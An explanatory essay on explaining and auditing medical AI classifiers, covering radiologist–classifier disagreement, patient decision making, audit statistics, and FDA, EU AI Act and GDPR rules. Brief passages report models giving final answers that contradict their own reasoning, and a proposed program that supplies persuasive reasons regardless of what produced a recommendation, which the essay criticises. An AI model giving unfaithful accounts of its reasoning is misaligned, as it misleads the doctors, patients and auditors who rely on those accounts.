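Leading models are now very good at reasoning in text, so their errors in reading images stand out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, many about everyday pictures. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Across all 18, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). An AI judge sorted the errors, and a second AI judge produced almost the same total for perception.

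More reasoning did little to correct this. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four questions in a related group correctly on every attempt. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason less, its score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision tasks. The pictures weren't medical, and the questions were ones that models had already got wrong. But reading a scan also involves judging positions and counting, and a long explanation based on a wrong count of nodules would still be wrong.

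The study also found that in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by the smallest models, the model reached the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

### Tying the report to the findings

Some developers now try to train models to give accurate reasons. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding a model for correct findings and locations in its reasoning as well as for a correct report. Rewarding both worked much better than rewarding either alone. When training didn't check each finding together with its location, the model tended to write identical findings for different parts of the chest.

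*MIRROR* (2026) takes a stricter approach, because a report by a model that receives the image may be "difficult to audit precisely because it reads well". Its classifier predicts the findings, another component locates them, and a language model writes the report from those results without receiving the image. The report can't add a finding that the classifier didn't predict.

A report written from a classifier's output can be faithful to that output without showing what produced it. If the classifier detected only chest drains, a well-written report could still describe a collapsed left lung and give the drain's position as the location of the collapse.

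## Justifying a result to a patient, an auditor or a court

A patient, an auditor and a judge can all ask a hospital to justify the same result, but they need different answers. The patient has to decide what to do next. The auditor wants to know whether the hospital should be using the classifier. The judge applies the law, which may or may not require an explanation.

### When the radiologist sees nothing

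Suppose the classifier flags the X-ray of the patient with the cough and fever, but a radiologist sees clear lungs in the same image. A colleague who had flagged it could say where to look, but the classifier outputs only a score.

In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra compares this with peer disagreement, the philosophical problem of how far you should change your mind when somebody about as reliable as you disagrees. On the equal weight view, you should split the difference, so if one doctor puts the chance of a disease at 0.3 and an equally good doctor puts it at 0.7, both should move to 0.5. On the steadfast view, you may reasonably keep your opinion. A Bayesian treats the other verdict as one more piece of evidence and uses probability theory to work out how much it should count.

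A classifier may well be the radiologist's peer in this sense. Mishra cites a 2019 review by Liu and colleagues of studies that tested models and health professionals on the same images. Across each study's best result for each group, sensitivity averaged 87.0 per cent for the models and 86.4 per cent for the professionals, and specificity averaged 92.5 and 90.5 per cent respectively.

The classifier from the table in the first section flags 90 of 100 patients with the disease and clears 810 of 900 without it. For simplicity, this example assumes that the radiologist has the same error rates and that the two make their mistakes independently.

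| | Both flag | Only the classifier flags | Only the radiologist flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy | 9 | 81 | 81 | 729 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 90 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 90 patients whom only the classifier flags, 9 have pneumonia. That is 10 per cent, the same as before anyone looked at the X-ray, so the classifier's flag and the radiologist's all-clear cancel out. A flag from the classifier alone means a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia, and an all-clear from the radiologist alone means 1.2 per cent. Averaging the two would give about 26 per cent, more than twice the correct figure.

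The 10 per cent figure, though, assumes that the classifier and the radiologist make errors independently. If they miss the same 10 patients, then none of the patients flagged only by the classifier has pneumonia. If the classifier catches all 10 that the radiologist misses, and raises false alarms about the same 90 healthy patients, then every patient flagged only by the classifier has it. Both have a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent in all these cases, so a hospital that knows only how accurate each one is can't tell which is more likely to be right when they disagree. To find out, it has to follow up earlier disagreements and count how often each was right.

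### Whether the patient can share in the decision

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque systems conflict with an ideal of modern medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and reach a decision together in light of the patient's values. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A doctor should normally follow a source that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than human experts.
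2. Some opaque AI systems will become such sources.
3. Nobody can explain why an opaque system produces a particular output.
4. So a doctor who follows one can't explain its recommendation to the patient.
5. Without that explanation, the patient can't make an informed decision.

In one hypothetical case, a network that uses hundreds of facts about each patient estimates that a patient called Mary has a 92 per cent risk of an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why her risk is so high, and the doctor can only cite the network's accuracy. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts well above hormone treatment. Mary would much prefer the hormones. The doctor can tell her about the side effects of each treatment, but nobody can tell her why the network ranked hormones so much lower.

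Doctors already use tests and drugs they can't explain, but Bjerring and Busch argue that these cases differ from neural networks. When a doctor doesn't understand a blood test, some specialist usually does. If nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can still tell the patient who took part in the trials and what happened to them. A network might rely on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to anyone even if it were discovered.

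The comparison with drugs partly works against them. If a hospital has tested a classifier properly, its doctors can also tell patients whom it was tested on and how often it was wrong. They still can't tell Mary which facts about her produced the 92 per cent. That matters a great deal in her case because, as with the prediction Schmidt and colleagues discuss, no test can confirm the result in time. The patient with the cough is better off because a CT scan can show patches that an X-ray misses, and if it shows pneumonia, the doctor can explain the cough from ordinary medical knowledge.

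The first premise is also doubtful for many current systems. Bjerring and Busch mention a network that made referral decisions from eye scans with an error rate of 5.5 per cent, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 per cent for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the specialists could also use the patient's history and notes. Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will have all that information too. Until systems do, a doctor who has information about the patient that the classifier lacks has a good reason not to follow it automatically.

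### What a reason does for the doctor

Reasons may be more useful to the doctor than to the patient. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who plans one treatment while a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into why ethnicity matters, learns of a genetic tendency she had overlooked and changes her mind. She might instead have found that the model was wrong and overruled it.

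A doctor who disagrees with an opaque model can keep to her own judgement, which will be worse on average if the model is more accurate than she is, or she can follow the model without knowing what was wrong with her judgement. Lim and colleagues warn that she may also be tempted to make up a reason for the model's advice, and so deceive herself and the patient. They quote the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who write that with an opaque system "a disagreement is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Kempt and Nagel would bring in another doctor when the first one and the system disagree.

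Lim and colleagues accept that deferring to the model would have led to the same treatment in their first example, but the reason taught the doctor something she can use for other patients. They don't think this advantage is decisive, since an opaque model may be accurate enough to outweigh it. They also count an explanation only if it closely matches what the model does.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help anyone judge the result. Lim and colleagues discuss an example from Muralidharan and colleagues, in which software recommends comfort care over chemotherapy for a man called Hal, largely because he plays badminton. Badminton might indicate something relevant about his health, or it might be a quirk of the training data, and nobody in the consulting room can tell which. Lim and colleagues reply that better design and training would help. That may be true, but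 when researchers showed clinicians heat maps from a deliberately biased model, the maps didn't clearly help them avoid its mistakes.

Muralidharan and colleagues suggest a different remedy, a second program that supplies good reasons for a recommendation, whether or not those reasons produced it. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. The comparison is fair for treatment advice, where a clever argument can be hard to fault, but it is a weaker objection for X-rays, where the radiologist can check any patch the program marks. However, a program that always marks a patch will also mark one for false alarms, so the hospital would have to test how often the marked patches contain an abnormality.

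### An error rate as a reason

Mishra argues that doctors can use opaque models responsibly, and share decisions with patients, without explanations. They instead need good evidence of the model's reliability and their own. A tested error rate can then be one of the reasons a patient weighs.

In the pneumonia case, the doctor could tell the patient, "The software flagged your X-ray, but our radiologist disagrees. When that has happened here before, about one patient in ten had pneumonia." A patient taking drugs that suppress the immune system might ask for a CT scan and antibiotics immediately, because an untreated infection could be fatal. A healthy young patient who once reacted badly to antibiotics might prefer to wait a day and come back if the fever gets worse. Both patients can make a sensible decision for their circumstances without knowing which pixels led the software to flag the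 X-ray.

That answers Bjerring and Busch for many diagnoses, but the one-in-ten figure comes from the hospital's patients in general. Pneumonia may look different, and may be more common, in people with weak immune systems, and the hospital may have seen too few of them to give a separate figure. A reason based on their own lungs would help these patients most, because the statistics about them are poor.

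### Contesting a result

Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong needs grounds for challenging it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call a decision contestable if the person it affects receives enough information to demand that it be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether the model should be used at all.

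A bank might tell a rejected customer that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan. The customer can then apply again after a pay rise, but the explanation helps them contest the refusal only if it exposes a mistake, such as an old salary in the bank's records. Huang and Grote think counterfactual explanations of this kind are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people choose and test a limited number of changes.

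Patients could hardly do this with the pixels of an X-ray, but unlike the bank's customer, they can contest the result with a second opinion or another test, because whether someone has pneumonia doesn't depend on the hospital's decision. If a clerk had filed somebody else's X-ray under the patient's name, a new X-ray would probably reveal the mistake, while an explanation of the classifier's output would describe the wrong person's lungs. Access to further tests therefore matters more for a diagnosis than access to the model.

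Huang and Grote write that experts should produce the evidence for a model's reliability through documentation, validation, audits and monitoring. The public is then entitled to assurance that the experts have done this to a proper standard.

### What an auditor can check without reading the model

An auditor can learn a lot about a classifier without inspecting its weights. The most important check is a test on scans that the developers never had, with a reference standard such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease. The auditor should report the results separately by age, sex, severity, machine and hospital, because an average can hide poor results in a subgroup. The test must also use the threshold that the hospital will use. An audit that measured only the area under the curve would have passed the classifier that ranked Stanford's patients well but missed nearly all their oedema.

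Auditors should also check what the labels measure. Huang and Grote mention a case in which developers used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical needs. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still underestimate the needs of patients who have had less money spent on them.

Once a hospital is using the classifier, monitoring can detect changes in its output. The classifier in the table flags 18 per cent of scans. If that rises to 30 per cent one month, the cause may be a flu epidemic, a new machine or a software update, and somebody has to find out which. But a steady rate doesn't show that the classifications are correct.

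Missed cases are the hardest to monitor. In the table, 10 of the 820 patients whom the classifier clears have the disease. If the hospital followed up 100 of these patients at random, it would find about one missed case, so to measure the miss rate it would have to follow up many people, most of them well.

To justify a result, the hospital should keep the image, the score, the threshold and the software version for every scan. An auditor can then reproduce a disputed result a year later, because a network with fixed weights should give the same score for the same image. The saved scans can also be used to test a new version before anyone relies on it. The hospital should record the radiologist's opinion before the radiologist sees the score. Otherwise, nobody can find out whether the radiologist or the network tends to be right when they disagree.

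These checks help people judge whether to trust the classifier. They don't explain why it gave a particular score, although a large difference between two groups of patients may suggest where to look for the reason.

### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 300 patients who have the disease and it finds every one. The true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the true rate is p, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of no misses in n cases is

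(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this comes to 4.9 per cent. A perfect result would be unlikely, but an auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence can't rule out any rate lower than that. To find the limit for other numbers of cases, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

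| Cases without an error | Highest error rate the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

Under the rule, checking a small subgroup requires screening a very large number of people. In the screening example, 6 women in 1,000 had breast cancer, so finding 300 cancers would require screening about 50,000 women. For an auditor checking a group that makes up 2 per cent of the women, the total would rise to 2.5 million, more than twenty times the number in the Swedish trial. Hospitals can save time by pooling old scans from many places, but they then have to assume that the group's scans look much the same on every machine.

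Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier works equally well in 20 independent groups, and the auditor investigates any group whose results are bad enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring by luck. There is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one group will look suspicious.

The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases.

### Finding one faulty clause

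Reviewing a written rule takes much less work. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline applied to patients under 8. If someone had typed 3 instead of 8, a pharmacist could spot the error just by reading the rule and fix it by changing one digit. Unless other rules depended on this one, the pharmacist would also know that the correction affected only children aged 3 to 7.

A classifier with a comparable fault would miss more disease in children of those ages. An auditor could find this only by testing the classifier on enough sick children in that age group. Retraining might fix the fault, but the auditor would then have to test the classifier again on the other patients.

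Reading the rules doesn't replace testing, however. A reviewer may share the author's mistaken belief, and two sensible rules can combine badly.

Hospitals that use opaque classifiers also have written rules for what happens after the score. In the Swedish trial, for example, two radiologists read every examination that scored 10. An auditor can read that rule, ask why examinations that scored 9 got only one reader, and propose a change whose effect on the workload is easy to predict.

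### The American exemption for reviewable advice

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The regulator's latest interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had itself replaced guidance from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but the conditions in the statute are. To qualify, software must meet all four:

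1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or signals and patterns from certain instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

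The fourth condition concerns reasons, and the FDA recommends that developers meet it with a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, detailed enough for doctors to judge whether the software suits their patients. The software should also point out anything unusual about the individual case, such as missing data. Most of this information gives reasons to believe the output. The agency adds that doctors can review a recommendation more easily if they can follow how the software applied its logic to the patient, and showing them this comes closer to explaining the output itself. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so using a learned model doesn't automatically rule out the exemption.

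Image classifiers fail the first condition, however well they meet the fourth. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images. It also counts pictures taken for other purposes if software analyses them for a medical purpose. A program that measures a lump with a published formula and an opaque network are therefore both devices, and a developer does not gain an exemption by building a readable prototype network.

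The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report with a suggested diagnosis, provided it meets the other conditions. The agency treats the same software as a device if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

Another of the agency's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did. But the FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. So a modern MYCIN probably wouldn't qualify for use in meningitis, where treatment can't wait, even though it could print its reasons.

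The FDA can clear an image classifier as a medical device even if the classifier provides no explanation for its results. The agency reviews devices for safety and effectiveness, and a developer can provide evidence of both by testing an opaque system. For example, the FDA cleared Aidoc's CT scan system, which uses a large pretrained network.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical classifiers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It qualifies if a product law listed in Annex I of the Act, such as one on medical devices, requires an outside body to assess it. It also qualifies if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, whatever product it belongs to.

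Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must include information that helps explain an output only where applicable. A hospital therefore receives mainly information about how far to trust the classifier, and sometimes an explanation of a particular score.

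Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. A radiologist who sees clear lungs must therefore be free to disregard the classifier's flag. The radiologist also needs information about when to do so, and for an opaque classifier most of that information has to come from testing.

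Article 86 of the Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient cannot use it for a pneumonia classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Annex III includes some medical uses, such as the triage of emergency patients. It is less clear whether that use includes software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list.

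Even where Article 86 applies, it requires reasons for the *decision*. A hospital might meet much of the requirement without explaining how the network produced the score, by telling the patient that the score prompted a second reading, in which a radiologist found a mass.

These duties don't apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which includes medical devices. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

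The Act's treatment of medical devices could change again. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving them to the part of Annex I where the Act applies only to a limited extent, but the final text moved only machinery. In December 2025, the European Commission had separately proposed making the medical-device laws the main framework for medical AI. Taylor Wessing expects the argument to continue over that proposal.

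### Explaining an automated decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, more directly requires an explanation of the output. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as too low. An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR's phrase means.

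In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The data-protection site datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as requiring the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

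This right normally covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A diagnosis that a radiologist makes after considering a score would usually fall outside it. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors nearly always followed the score. The argument would be stronger if the hospital let software clear X-rays without human review.

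If the right did apply to an X-ray, the hospital might struggle to honor it. A lender can tell a customer that a higher income would have raised the score, but a patient's data are thousands of brightness values, so the hospital would need to explain the result in terms of something like a patch in the lower left lung. The word "actually" also seems to exclude a plausible account invented by a second program. A concept bottleneck model could supply at least part of the explanation from its named findings, but for a network like CheXNet, someone would have to run experiments on the image.

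A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company may have to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.
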